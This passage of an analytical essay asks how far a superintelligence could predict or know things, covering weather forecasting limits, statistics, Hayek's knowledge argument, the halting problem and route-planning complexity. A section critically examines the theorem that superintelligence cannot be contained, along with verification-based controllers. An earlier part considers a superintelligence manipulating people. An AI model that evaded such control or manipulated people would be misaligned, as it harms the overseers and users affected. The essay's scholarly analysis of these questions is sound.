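Heninger and Johnson are more tentative about the human brain. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically or regularly, and nobody has settled whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic or mostly regular. They think it likely that chaos makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, but only plausible that some human abilities depend on the brain amplifying atomic-scale uncertainty.

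AI Impacts estimates that even the most accurate physically possible copy of a person's brain would stop matching the original within about a second, wherever the brain behaves chaotically. If so, a superintelligence could not manipulate someone by simulating their brain and testing messages on the copy. AI Impacts infers that people may be harder to "hack" than some writers on AI suppose.

The inference is weak, because people manipulate one another without simulating any neurons. A confidence trickster watches the victim's face and changes tactics when one fails, much as the mechanism on the pinball table corrects the ball. AI Impacts accepts that human behaviour also has reliable patterns, and says that rules of thumb about people may be the best predictors available even to a superintelligence. How much a skilled manipulator could achieve with such rules is an empirical question. AI Impacts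 proposes to look at the most effective brainwashing that humans have managed, but had not done so when it published the page.

### Testing the two-week limit on weather forecasts

Researchers have measured the limits of prediction more carefully for weather than for any other chaotic system. They usually judge a forecast by correlating its predicted departures from normal conditions with the actual departures, and call it useful while the correlation is at least 0.6. By this standard, the best forecasts of large-scale weather were useful about seven days ahead in the late 1980s and about ten days ahead three decades later.

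Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimated how much further ahead forecasts could reach in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019). They used the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) model, with grid cells about 9 kilometres across. For each of six starting dates, three in winter and three in summer, they ran two sets of ten forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. In the first set, the starting differences were as large as the real uncertainty about the atmosphere, and the forecasts became as different from one another as randomly chosen weather after 10 to 12 days. In the second set, the starting differences were a tenth as large, and this took 14 to 15 days.

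A gain of three or four days from a tenfold improvement is close to what the horizon formula gives if errors double daily. But the formula also implies that another tenfold improvement would add just as much again, and Zhang and colleagues found that it would add almost nothing. Their results fit a different equation for the error ε, measured as a share of its maximum:

*d*ε/*dt* = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

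The term αε represents the exponential growth of existing errors. The term β represents errors that small, fast processes such as thunderstorms keep adding, however well forecasters know the large-scale weather at the start. While ε is small, it grows from δ to Δ in a time of (1/α) ln[(αΔ + β)/(αδ + β)]. As δ shrinks to zero, this time approaches a finite limit, (1/α) ln(1 + αΔ/β). Meteorologists call this limit on prediction the real butterfly effect. When Zhang and colleagues put a starting error of one part in ten billion into their equation, the error curve was nearly identical to the one for a tenfold improvement.

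Forecasts of smaller weather systems fail sooner, within three days for features less than 200 kilometres across and within ten days for those less than 1,000 kilometres across. All these figures assume that errors in the computer model grow as they do in the real atmosphere. As a check, Zhang and colleagues ran a pair of ten-day forecasts on an American model with 3-kilometre cells, and the errors grew at about the same rate.

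Researchers have since used AI weather models to test the limit in a new way. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on records of past weather. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times, two for every day of 2020, and compared each with the actual weather. Then they repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent, and every forecast improved by at least 77 per cent. For 61 of the starting times, they optimised the starting conditions over 32 days, which required higher-precision arithmetic because the adjustments had to be so fine. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

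Vonich and Hakim could do this only because they already had the weather records for the following weeks. They call the result an existence proof and leave open whether anyone could find such starting conditions in time to make a forecast. The procedure is arguably closer to control than to prediction. GraphCast is chaotic and its starting conditions consist of about ten million numbers, so adjusting them gives a lot of power to steer the forecast towards a known outcome.

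Steering may not be the whole explanation. The 32-day record contains 64 times as many numbers as the starting conditions, so a model with badly wrong dynamics could hardly have followed it. On average, the adjustments also strengthened the tropical circulation, which weather-balloon measurements suggest was too weak in the original data. But when Vonich and Hakim fed the adjusted starting conditions into a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, which accounts for some of the difference. They conclude that the adjustments partly corrected the data and partly compensated for GraphCast's own flaws.

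A larger difficulty is that these AI models lack the real butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that they missed the rapid early growth of very small errors. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. They trained networks on a simple artificial system in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than networks trained on the full data. The networks trained on the full data reproduced the rapid error growth, which made their forecasts less accurate.

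Pangu-Weather follows the same pattern. Its developers trained separate networks to step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. Its forecasts are useful for 9.3 days when it runs in 24-hour steps, but for only 2.0 days in 1-hour steps, when its errors grow much more like those in physical models. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* recommends adding physical constraints to AI models to make them more reliable, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues' results suggest that greater realism could make the forecasts worse.

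GraphCast may follow the weather for a month partly because it lacks the process that limits real forecasts, which weakens the case for a 30-day horizon. But Vonich and Hakim compared GraphCast with the real atmosphere and suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather less than physical models imply. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also warn against assuming that an AI model is wrong whenever it disagrees with a physical one. A real forecast, made in advance, that stays useful well beyond two weeks would settle the matter, but neither study provides one.

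Physics World's *How far ahead can we predict the weather?* describes work by Wei Zhang and Zoltan Toth, who distrust estimates of how far ahead weather can be predicted when they are based on tiny errors, because nobody has observed how errors smaller than today's behave. They instead suppose that forecasters know the atmosphere's starting state perfectly. In their view, sunlight would still spoil the forecast, because its photons arrive with random quantum phases that nobody can know. They argue that all information about the starting state is lost once incoming sunlight has replaced all the energy in the atmosphere, which takes 129 ± 7 days.

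A rough calculation gives a similar figure. The atmosphere holds about 2.6 billion joules above each square metre of ground, and the Earth absorbs sunlight at about 240 watts per square metre, which would replace that energy in about 125 days. It is less clear why the time needed to replace the energy should limit prediction. Toth told Physics World that the equivalence came to them intuitively. But unpredictable photons start arriving at once, and if the atmosphere amplifies small disturbances as quickly as physical models do, they would spoil a forecast long before the energy had been replaced. The 129 days therefore look like an upper limit that real forecasts may never approach. Even under ideal conditions, forecasts as good as today's five-day ones would extend only to about 62 days, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Identify a Surprising 129-Day Limit for Predicting the Weather*.

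Forecasters have made progress beyond two weeks by estimating the chance that a whole week will be unusually wet or warm, which is easier than predicting whether it will rain on a given afternoon. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) holds that no model, whatever its design, can make skilful day-by-day forecasts of fast-changing weather past the chaotic horizon. But slower influences such as ocean temperature remain predictable for longer, and they change the odds of a wet or warm week.

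*Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to correct the habitual errors of existing models when forecasting average conditions three and four weeks ahead. On a scale where 0 is no better than the historical average for the time of year and 1 is perfect, the method doubled the average score of ECMWF's own AI model, from 0.03 to about 0.06. In ECMWF's live contest in autumn 2025, the team's entry came first for temperature, rainfall and air pressure at both ranges, ahead of 34 teams and six national and international forecasting centres. Even such a small improvement on the historical average can be worth a lot to a farmer or an electricity company that makes the same kind of decision every season. Co-author Judah Cohen says in GeekWeek's *Długoterminowa prognoza pogody na 6 tygodni. Jest nowy model* that Lorenz's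 two-week limit may have discouraged people from trying to forecast further ahead.

A similar impossibility argument has already failed. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall an estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data, but today's AI models rival the best physics-based models after training on about 40 years. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day that closely matched today, while neural networks learn general rules for how weather changes.

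### Does intelligence help less with long-term plans?

If events are harder to predict the further they are in the future, intelligence might matter less for running a company over ten years than for winning a court case next week. According to AI Impacts, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that short-term goals reward detailed prediction, where extra ability keeps helping, while long-term goals depend on rules of thumb that leave less room for improvement. Their evidence comes from Sweden, where doctors, lawyers and economists have higher measured cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that an AI running a company might have no advantage over a human chief executive who uses AI advisers for short-term tasks.

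AI Impacts partly agrees with this argument but raises several objections. It argues that how far ahead a plan looks matters less than how chaotic its surroundings are. Finding good rules of thumb is hard, so the best possible performance may still take great skill, even if each extra bit of intelligence adds less. A simpler explanation for the Swedish figures is that if chief executives need both charisma and intelligence, companies will sometimes accept less of one to get more of the other. AI Impacts also thinks it unlikely that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

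The Swedish data also cover only the range of human ability, so they are weak evidence about a machine far outside it. People usually pursue long-term goals through a series of short steps. A chess program cannot calculate from the opening to checkmate, but by repeatedly choosing slightly better moves than its opponent, it wins nearly every game. A company that made slightly better decisions than its rivals every week, and corrected its mistakes sooner, could pull ahead over ten years without forecasting the tenth year.

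In tests of human forecasters, skill made a considerable difference over most of a year, even in politics, but the evidence for longer periods is worse. Sotala describes the Good Judgment Project, a contest to estimate the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch or Greece leaving the European Union. Its best participants were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who usually disagreed about how far to trust experts, agreed that long-term political forecasts have almost no validity. They cited an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein also asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different,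 but nobody can say how.

Poor human forecasting does not prove that no intelligence could do much better. Sotala reports research on why some professions develop expertise and others do not. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon find out whether they were right, while intelligence analysts face a new problem each time and may never find out. Long-range political forecasters are in the same position as the analysts, so they may do badly because they get too little practice, because the future is too chaotic, or both.

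A direct test of Barak and Edelman's claim would compare AI systems with superforecasters on questions that take a week, a year and ten years to resolve. If the claim is right, the AI systems' lead should shrink as the period grows. But the full test would take ten years, and an AI would have to wait just as long to learn from the ten-year results.

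## What cannot be known because the information is missing, lost or private?

A forecaster has to wait ten years to check a ten-year forecast, and thinking harder will not supply the missing data. Many questions that have nothing to do with chaos also can't be answered by reasoning alone, because the evidence is unavailable. Sometimes nobody has collected it, sometimes fire or decay has scattered it, and sometimes it exists only in the heads of people who have not shared it.

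### How many tosses it takes

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to be biased so that it comes up heads 51 per cent of the time, and the only evidence is a record of tosses. After 100 tosses, a fair coin gives about 50 heads and the biased one about 51, but luck typically shifts the count by 5. After 10,000 tosses, the expected counts are 5,000 and 5,100, and luck typically shifts them by 50. The best rule is then to call the coin biased if there are more than 5,050 heads, but this is still wrong about one time in six. Reducing the error rate to one in twenty takes about 27,000 tosses.

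The gap between the expected counts grows in proportion to the number of tosses, but the effect of luck grows only with the square root of that number. The number of tosses needed to tell the coins apart is therefore proportional to the inverse square of the difference between them. Telling 50 per cent from 50.1 takes about 2.7 million tosses, a hundred times as many as telling 50 from 51.

Cleverer analysis helps very little here. In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that no test can beat comparing how probable the record is under each hypothesis, which for a coin means counting heads. An observer who stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs about 13,000 tosses on average instead of 27,000, and no method can do better. Whether the coin is fair or biased is one bit of information, but each toss supplies only about 0.00007 bits towards it, so a full bit takes at least 14,000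 tosses.

A clever observer would look for other evidence, but that requires getting hold of the coin. Weighing it or filming its flight might then show within minutes whether it is fair, and looking at both sides would expose a coin with two heads.

### What a superintelligence could learn from an apple

Yudkowsky thinks people badly underrate how much a little data can reveal. In his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), humans have an average IQ of 140 and receive a binary message from stars that brighten or dim one at a time. The message is 4,194,304 bits long and takes seven weeks to arrive. It almost repeats itself every 16,384 bits, so analysts work out that it is a picture with 512 cells in each row and 32 bits in each cell. After years of work they have two theories of what it shows. A second picture comes ten years after the first, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour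 the theory that the objects in it move in five-dimensional space. The fifth picture looks almost exactly as the physicists expect. The senders think slowly and are not very intelligent, and the humans outwit them within three of the senders' days.

Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but he thinks this limit is far beyond anything people achieve. The limit is that of Solomonoff induction, an idealised procedure that considers every hypothesis a computer program can express. It halves a program's starting weight for each extra bit of length, then discards the programs that mispredict the data. It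 needs infinite computing power, so no machine could run it exactly.

A webcam frame contains millions of bits, but they are mostly about the apple's skin, the lighting and the camera. This weakens a simple argument for Yudkowsky's view, that one frame is more than enough to pick out general relativity because a program simulating the theory might take only some tens of thousands of bits. Similarly, ten thousand coin tosses produce ten thousand bits of data but very little information about the coin's bias.

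The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argued in detail in 2023 that a superintelligence could learn only so much from a few frames of video. He agrees that it could work out that solid objects exist in three dimensions and speed up as they fall. But he argues that each later frame would add less, and asks what frame 21 could reveal that the first 20 had not.

Gravity itself is much harder to infer. Two apples filmed falling side by side do not visibly approach each other, which seems to contradict Newton's law that all masses attract one another. If the apples weigh 100 grams each and hang half a metre apart, they attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. titotal understates the resulting acceleration by a factor of more than ten, but even with the correct figure, each apple moves only a little over a nanometre in ten seconds, hundreds of times less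 than the wavelength of visible light. A gentle breeze pushes an apple nearly ten billion times harder. To measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

Many other explanations fit the film equally well. The ground might push or pull on everything equally, or the camera might be aboard an accelerating spaceship. The true explanation requires an object out of shot that is 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple, so a method that prefers simple hypotheses will not rank it highly. titotal also reveals that his own pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, so neither relativity nor Newtonian gravity was involved in producing them.

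The spaceship example weakens Yudkowsky's claim less than titotal supposes. Einstein began working toward general relativity in 1907 when he noticed that gravity feels the same as acceleration, and a machine watching an apple might well have the same idea. But it would have no reason to believe the full theory, because the evidence for that came from tiny discrepancies, such as Mercury's orbit turning 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's laws predict.

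Yudkowsky said only that the machine would consider the hypothesis, while titotal attacks the claim that the machine would find it probable. The second claim is the one that matters to anyone who wants to use the knowledge, because the right theory is of little use to an engineer if thousands of others fit just as well.

Yudkowsky's broader point, that people leave much of their data unused, has better support. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes by training on about 170,000 structures that biologists had already published. A real superintelligence would also start with the whole scientific literature, including Cavendish's results, and titotal agrees that it would be far less constrained than his hypothetical machine, which has only two frames to work from. Even the people in Yudkowsky's story have to revise their physics heavily when the third picture arrives,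 and they later learn a great deal by reading the aliens' papers.

The coin arithmetic also applies to questions that nobody has investigated. Suppose a new drug kills one patient in 10,000 through a mechanism that nothing in the literature suggests. A trial would need about 30,000 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such death.

### A letter that nobody copied

Suppose a woman wrote a letter in 1850, showed it to no one and burned it. Landauer's argument about erased bits implies that a different letter would have left a slightly different mixture of ash, smoke and light, so in that sense the text still exists.

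Nobody could recover the text of a document burned about 176 years ago from its smoke and firelight. A molecule of air collides with others several billion times a second, and each collision magnifies any error in its measured path roughly a hundredfold, so a calculation that traced the smoke's motion backwards would fail within nanoseconds. Quantum mechanics also makes it impossible to measure the exact state of the smoke, so recovering the text would require physically reversing the motion of the particles. By now the smoke has mixed with the whole atmosphere, and some of the firelight that left through a window is about 176 light years away, where nothing can catch up with it.

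Guessing would not help either. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that English contains about one bit of information per letter, so a text of 2,000 characters is one of about 10⁶⁰⁰ plausible texts. A superintelligence could write a convincing letter in the woman's style, but neither it nor anyone else could tell whether she had written those words.

The letter might be recoverable if it had left a trace, such as the dent of her pen on the sheet below. When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it charred a library of papyrus scrolls at Herculaneum but did not destroy them. In 2024 three researchers won a prize for using X-ray scans and machine learning to read more than 2,000 Greek characters from a scroll that was still rolled up. Until recently scholars could have called that text lost. Surviving objects probably contain a great deal that nobody has yet learned to read, and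 better tools could recover much of it.

The same distinction applies to reviving the dead. The nineteenth-century Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov hoped that science would one day resurrect everyone's ancestors by gathering their scattered particles. DNA can survive in cold ground for hundreds of thousands of years, but a human genome holds only about 6 × 10⁹ bits. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. If each stores about five bits, together they hold 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, some 80,000 times as much as the genome. These connections, which store most of a person's memories, decay within days of death unless somebody preserves them.

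A clone made from a dead person's DNA would be like an identical twin born later, with none of the original's memories. A machine could also use letters, photographs and other people's recollections to build someone who matched every surviving record. But a vast number of different people would match those records equally well, so the machine would produce a likeness rather than recover the original person. Whether someone whose brain was carefully preserved could be recovered is still an open question, because it depends on how much of the brain's structure the preservation kept.

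### Hayek and the price of tin

Much useful information exists, but no single person has all of it. The Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek made this the centre of his case against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He was answering Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner, who had argued that a well-informed planning board could run an economy efficiently. Hayek agreed that if one mind had all the relevant facts, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic, but he denied that anyone could ever collect those facts.

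Hayek thought the difficulty for a planning board was getting knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place, since it could appoint experts to supply scientific knowledge. A shipper, for example, makes a living by knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty, and a manager knows that a certain machine is standing idle. Statistics cannot convey such knowledge, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences often matter for the decision. Much of this knowledge is also out of date by the time a report reaches the capital.

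Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without collecting it. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price goes up. Tin users then economise and makers of substitutes produce more, though hardly any of them know why the price rose. Hayek compares these people to an engineer watching a few dials. He grants that a single mind with all the information could conceivably have reached the same solution.

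By the 1960s Lange was describing the market as a computing device from before the electronic age, and said that a computer could solve the planners' equations in under half a second, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*. His answer missed Hayek's main point, because even a fast computer needs someone to enter the data.

### Moving the knowledge to headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI could supply data as well as process it. It can read old paperwork, learn from recordings of how experts work, and find patterns that no person would notice. Once a shopkeeper's intuitive knowledge of the neighbourhood is in a database, head office can use it too.

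They model this with a headquarters and two local managers, such as a café chain and the people who run its branches. Owning a café gives its manager a reason to put effort into it. Coordination by headquarters multiplies the value of that effort by λ, while a manager who goes it alone keeps only a fraction α of it. If local knowledge cannot leave the manager's head, the managers should own the cafés. If it can be transferred, central ownership is better whenever

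λ > 1 + 3α

So if a manager alone would keep a fifth of the value, central ownership wins once coordination adds more than 60 per cent.

The other constraint is how many branches headquarters can keep track of. With *N* managers, of whom it can handle *K*, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

For central control of a hundred cafés to be worthwhile at the same α, coordination must multiply value by 2.4 if headquarters can follow only fifty of them, but by 1.2 if it can follow them all. AI raises *K*, the number of cafés headquarters can follow, so central control becomes worthwhile in more cases.

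The algebra shows what follows if local knowledge becomes transferable, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig rely on examples to argue that it will. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a central computer system to schedule when each shop mixed dough and handed out free samples. Between 1977 and 2007, the share of American retail sales and employment in firms with a single shop fell from about half to a third. Both examples predate modern AI, and lower prices at big chains may explain much of the decline in single-shop firms' share. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that people still do better at some physical and social tasks and with rare cases, but expect that advantage to shrink.

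Goldfarb points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge can also flow the other way. In a franchise, much of the hard-won expertise in marketing and supply chains is at headquarters, and the branches work from a manual. With a good AI, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock without the franchise. He adds that this depends on AI being widely available.

Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that large companies can plan, while whole countries cannot, because even a highly centralised firm buys and sells at prices that outsiders help to set. His example is General Motors, which built elaborate central controls in the early 1920s and then found in the downturn of 1924 that it had no reliable figures for sales of its own cars. But its president, Alfred Sloan, fixed the problem by collecting more data centrally,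 making dealers report their sales and paying an outside firm for registration data.

AI companies disagree about this too. In July 2026 Thinking Machines cited Hayek and wrote that pooling knowledge for "a centralized intelligence faces the same challenge" as central planning (quoted on an economics blog by DBx, 2026). DBx adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can, but AI, unlike an abacus, can observe what happens in a shop.

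### People who would rather not tell

Sensors do not remove people's reasons for hiding what they know. Soviet factory managers understated what their plants could produce, because high output one year meant a higher target the next. HumanProgress makes a similar point about consumers, who may hoard or barter to escape a planner's attention, making the planner's data unreliable.

Private information can prevent trades that would benefit both sides. Suppose a piano's owner and a possible buyer each value it at somewhere between nothing and £1,000, with all values equally likely, and each knows only their own value. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, without an outside subsidy, no voluntary arrangement can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the piano more, because both sides can gain by misstating their values. Under the best possible arrangement without a subsidy,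 the sale goes through only if the buyer values the piano at least £250 more than the owner does, and about 16 per cent of the possible benefit is lost.

The theorem applies equally to markets and planners. A cleverer mediator could not get round it, but a machine that had read the buyer's messages might, because it could estimate the true value without asking. That would end the privacy the theorem assumes, and whether people would accept this is a political question. Acemoglu (2023) warns that an authority with enough information may still use it badly. In his view, Stalin knew enough about Ukraine in the early 1930s and used that knowledge to extract as much grain as possible during a famine that killed about five million people.

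### Preferences that do not exist yet

Some information about people's preferences may not exist until they have to choose. Buchanan, in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), argues that people form preferences by choosing, so even an omniscient designer could not know in advance what a market would produce, unless people lack free will. Davidson borrows an example from the economist Lynne Kiesling, who asks what you would pay for a can of grapefruit sparkling water. Most people have no answer until they are thirsty at an airport, choosing between a free drinking fountain and a $1.99 can.

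A choice that has not been made yet may still be predictable, just as forecasters can often predict a storm before it forms. Davidson accepts that an AI with local weather data and past sales could predict busy days for cold drinks. To show that choices are unpredictable, Buchanan needs the stronger claim that nothing about people beforehand determines what they will choose, which few forecasters of human behaviour would accept.

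Demand for new products is harder to predict. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979, and it sold. The Cosmos Institute concludes that no amount of data about what consumers said they wanted would have produced it. But Morita had watched people carry large stereos to the beach, so some of the evidence was available to an observer who could interpret it. A machine could make similar bets, but it would have to put the product on sale to learn whether they were right.

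### How much records reveal about one person

A planner with a large file on every citizen might still be unable to predict much about any one of them. In 2017 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and his colleagues set up the Fragile Families Challenge to test how much can be predicted from such files. They used a study that had followed several thousand American children, most of them born to unmarried parents, since their birth around 2000. Teams received almost 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, collected up to the child's ninth birthday, and had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers gave the teams the outcomes for half of the families and scored their predictions on families whose outcomes were withheld.

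The results, published in 2020, were poor. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best of 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model using four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well as the best machine-learning models. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that the data limited accuracy more than the methods did.

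Two thousand families is a small sample for 13,000 variables, so more people might be enough to improve the results. Danish researchers tried that with life2vec, a model built like a language model but trained on the health, work and income records of millions of Danes. In a study published in 2023, they used it to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years. It did about 11 per cent better than the next best method and was right about 78 per cent of the time on a sample in which half had died.

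That is a real improvement, but death is easier to predict from medical records than grades are from a survey, and testing on equal numbers of people who died and people who survived makes the task look easier than it is. If 1.5 per cent of people that age die within four years, and the model is right about 78 per cent of those who die and 78 per cent of those who survive, only about one in twenty of the people it marks as likely to die would actually die in that time.

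Ian Lundberg, Salganik and others interviewed 40 families from the Fragile Families study to learn why the predictions had failed. In 2024 they reported that some influences on the outcomes came after the last survey, and that the surveys had not measured others. Data on more families would help a model learn how the recorded variables relate to the outcomes, but the missing information could only come from asking or observing each family.

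## Which problems would stay too hard for any computer?

A delivery firm can look up every distance it needs to plan the shortest round trip through a hundred addresses, but there are about 5 × 10¹⁵⁵ possible routes. Many problems like this have a correct answer, but every known method that is sure to find it takes impossibly long on large cases. For a smaller group of problems, no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

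### Will this program ever stop?

Programmers would like a tool that could check any program and report whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved, in effect, that no such tool can exist. This is the halting problem, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes any program and any input, and always reports correctly whether that program would stop on that input.
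2. Use H to write a second program, D. D takes the text of a program and runs H to find out whether that program would stop if its input were its own text. If H reports that it would stop, D goes into an endless loop. If H reports that it would not, D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. If D stops, H must have reported that it would loop. If D loops, H must have reported that it would stop.
4. Either way H was wrong, so there is no such program.

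Computer scientists call a problem undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly. The halting problem is undecidable even for a superintelligence running on a computer, because the proof of its undecidability covers every possible program.

But the proof rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Most programs that people write are easy to judge. For example, a program that counts to ten and then exits will stop. Some short programs are much harder. A program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop when it finds one. It would stop only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. Deciding whether it stops therefore requires settling the conjecture, and the halting problem gives no reason to think that is impossible.

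### The containment theorem

The best-known attempt to apply this to AI is *Superintelligence cannot be contained* by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, a 2016 preprint published in a journal in 2021. They call a machine containable if some control procedure blocks it whenever its actions would harm people and lets it run otherwise. Such a procedure has to decide whether a given program will do harm on a given input, and they prove that no procedure can do this for every program. For any program T, one can write a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program harms people only if T stops, so a perfect harm detector would also solve the halting problem.

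The proof in "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the title. It applies to every kind of software, including the apps on a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this and note that people use phones every day without proof that opening an app won't start a nuclear war. Their doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence may be right, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

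The definition also requires a controller that never allows a harmful program or blocks a harmless one. The theorem does not rule out a controller that blocks every program it cannot prove safe. Such a controller would never let a harmful program through, but it would also block some harmless ones, so its value would depend on whether enough useful programs remained. Engineers can make a program easier to prove safe by writing it with a proof in mind. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that seL4, the core of an operating system with about 9,000 lines of code, meets its specification. Alfonseca and colleagues argue that such proofs work only for restricted programs and inputs, whereas a machine that helps with epidemics or poverty would take in the state of the whole world. This is a good reason to expect verification to be hard, but it is a separate argument from the theorem.

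By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial question about which outputs a program gives for which inputs is undecidable. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) infers from this that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes this, arguing that Rice's theorem does not in general apply to traits such as being intelligent, moral or contained. One reason to agree is that these traits depend on more than inputs and outputs. A program that takes a million years to give brilliant answers is not intelligent in any useful sense, and whether an output does harm depends on what equipment receives it.

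Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with busy beavers. These are very simple machines that start on a blank tape and write more marks before stopping than any other machine with the same number of internal states. Identifying them is undecidable in general. In 2016 about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved, because people believed they would run for ever but couldn't prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof. The longest-running one that stops does so after 47,176,870 steps. The six-state case is far harder, since a machine found in 2010 runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before it stops. Researchers can still tackle each size separately, with methods made for it.

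The halting problem is decidable in principle for real computers, because their memory is finite. A checker can run the program until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, in which case it will repeat itself for ever. But a computer with one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of eight billion possible states, so for real machines the obstacle is usually how long the calculation would take.

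### Twenty, fifty and a hundred stops

Suppose a company wants to link a hundred towns with as little cable as possible. In 1956 Joseph Kruskal proved that it can always do this by going through the possible links from shortest to longest and building each one unless it would close a loop. The resulting network is called a minimum spanning tree. No similarly simple rule is known that always finds the shortest round trip through the same towns.

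One method is to try every route. With *n* stops there are (*n* − 1)!/2 routes, because the starting point and the direction don't matter. A better method, which Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962, takes about *n*² × 2ⁿ steps. For each group of stops and each possible last stop, it stores only the shortest path through that group. The table gives the time each method would need on a computer that checks a billion routes or performs a billion steps a second. The last column is for an imaginary method that takes *n*³ steps.

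| Stops | Every route | Held and Karp | *n*³ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 years | 0.4 seconds | 8 microseconds |
| 50 | 10⁴⁶ years | 90 years | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 100 | 10¹³⁹ years | 4 × 10¹⁷ years | 1 millisecond |

Held and Karp's method is far faster, but for 100 stops it would still need about 30 million times the age of the universe. Each extra stop slightly more than doubles the time, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more stops. With the imaginary method, the same increase in speed would allow ten times as many stops.

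Computer scientists use this difference to classify problems. P contains the yes-or-no problems that some method can always solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as *n*³. NP contains those for which anyone can quickly check a proposed proof of a yes. "Is there a round trip shorter than 1,000 kilometres?" is in NP, because anyone shown such a route can add up its distances. Route planning is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A fast method for it, or for any other NP-hard problem, would therefore give a fast method for all of NP. The P versus NP question is whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly.

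A real case shows how far apart finding and proving can be. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. By June, researchers had shown that no route could be more than 69 units shorter than his, out of 855,597. Proving that his route was the shortest took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*

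### No fast method found, or none to find?

For most NP-hard problems, nobody has found a fast method and nobody has proved that none exists. Only a proof would establish a hard limit. AI produced such proofs for several problems in the autumn of 2026.

Kruskal's rule needs the links in order of length, and sorting them takes longer than reading them. Researchers had spent decades looking for a method that takes time proportional to the size of the network and makes no random choices. Their best method exceeded that time only by a factor that stays below about five for any network anyone could build. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song closed the gap in November. They credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention",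 and say that they then checked and simplified its work. Aaronson adds that his wife, also a complexity theorist, had spent about two years on the problem. The only obstacle had been that nobody knew such a method. The practical gain is small, though, and no later method can do fundamentally better, because a method that skips some links might miss the shortest one.

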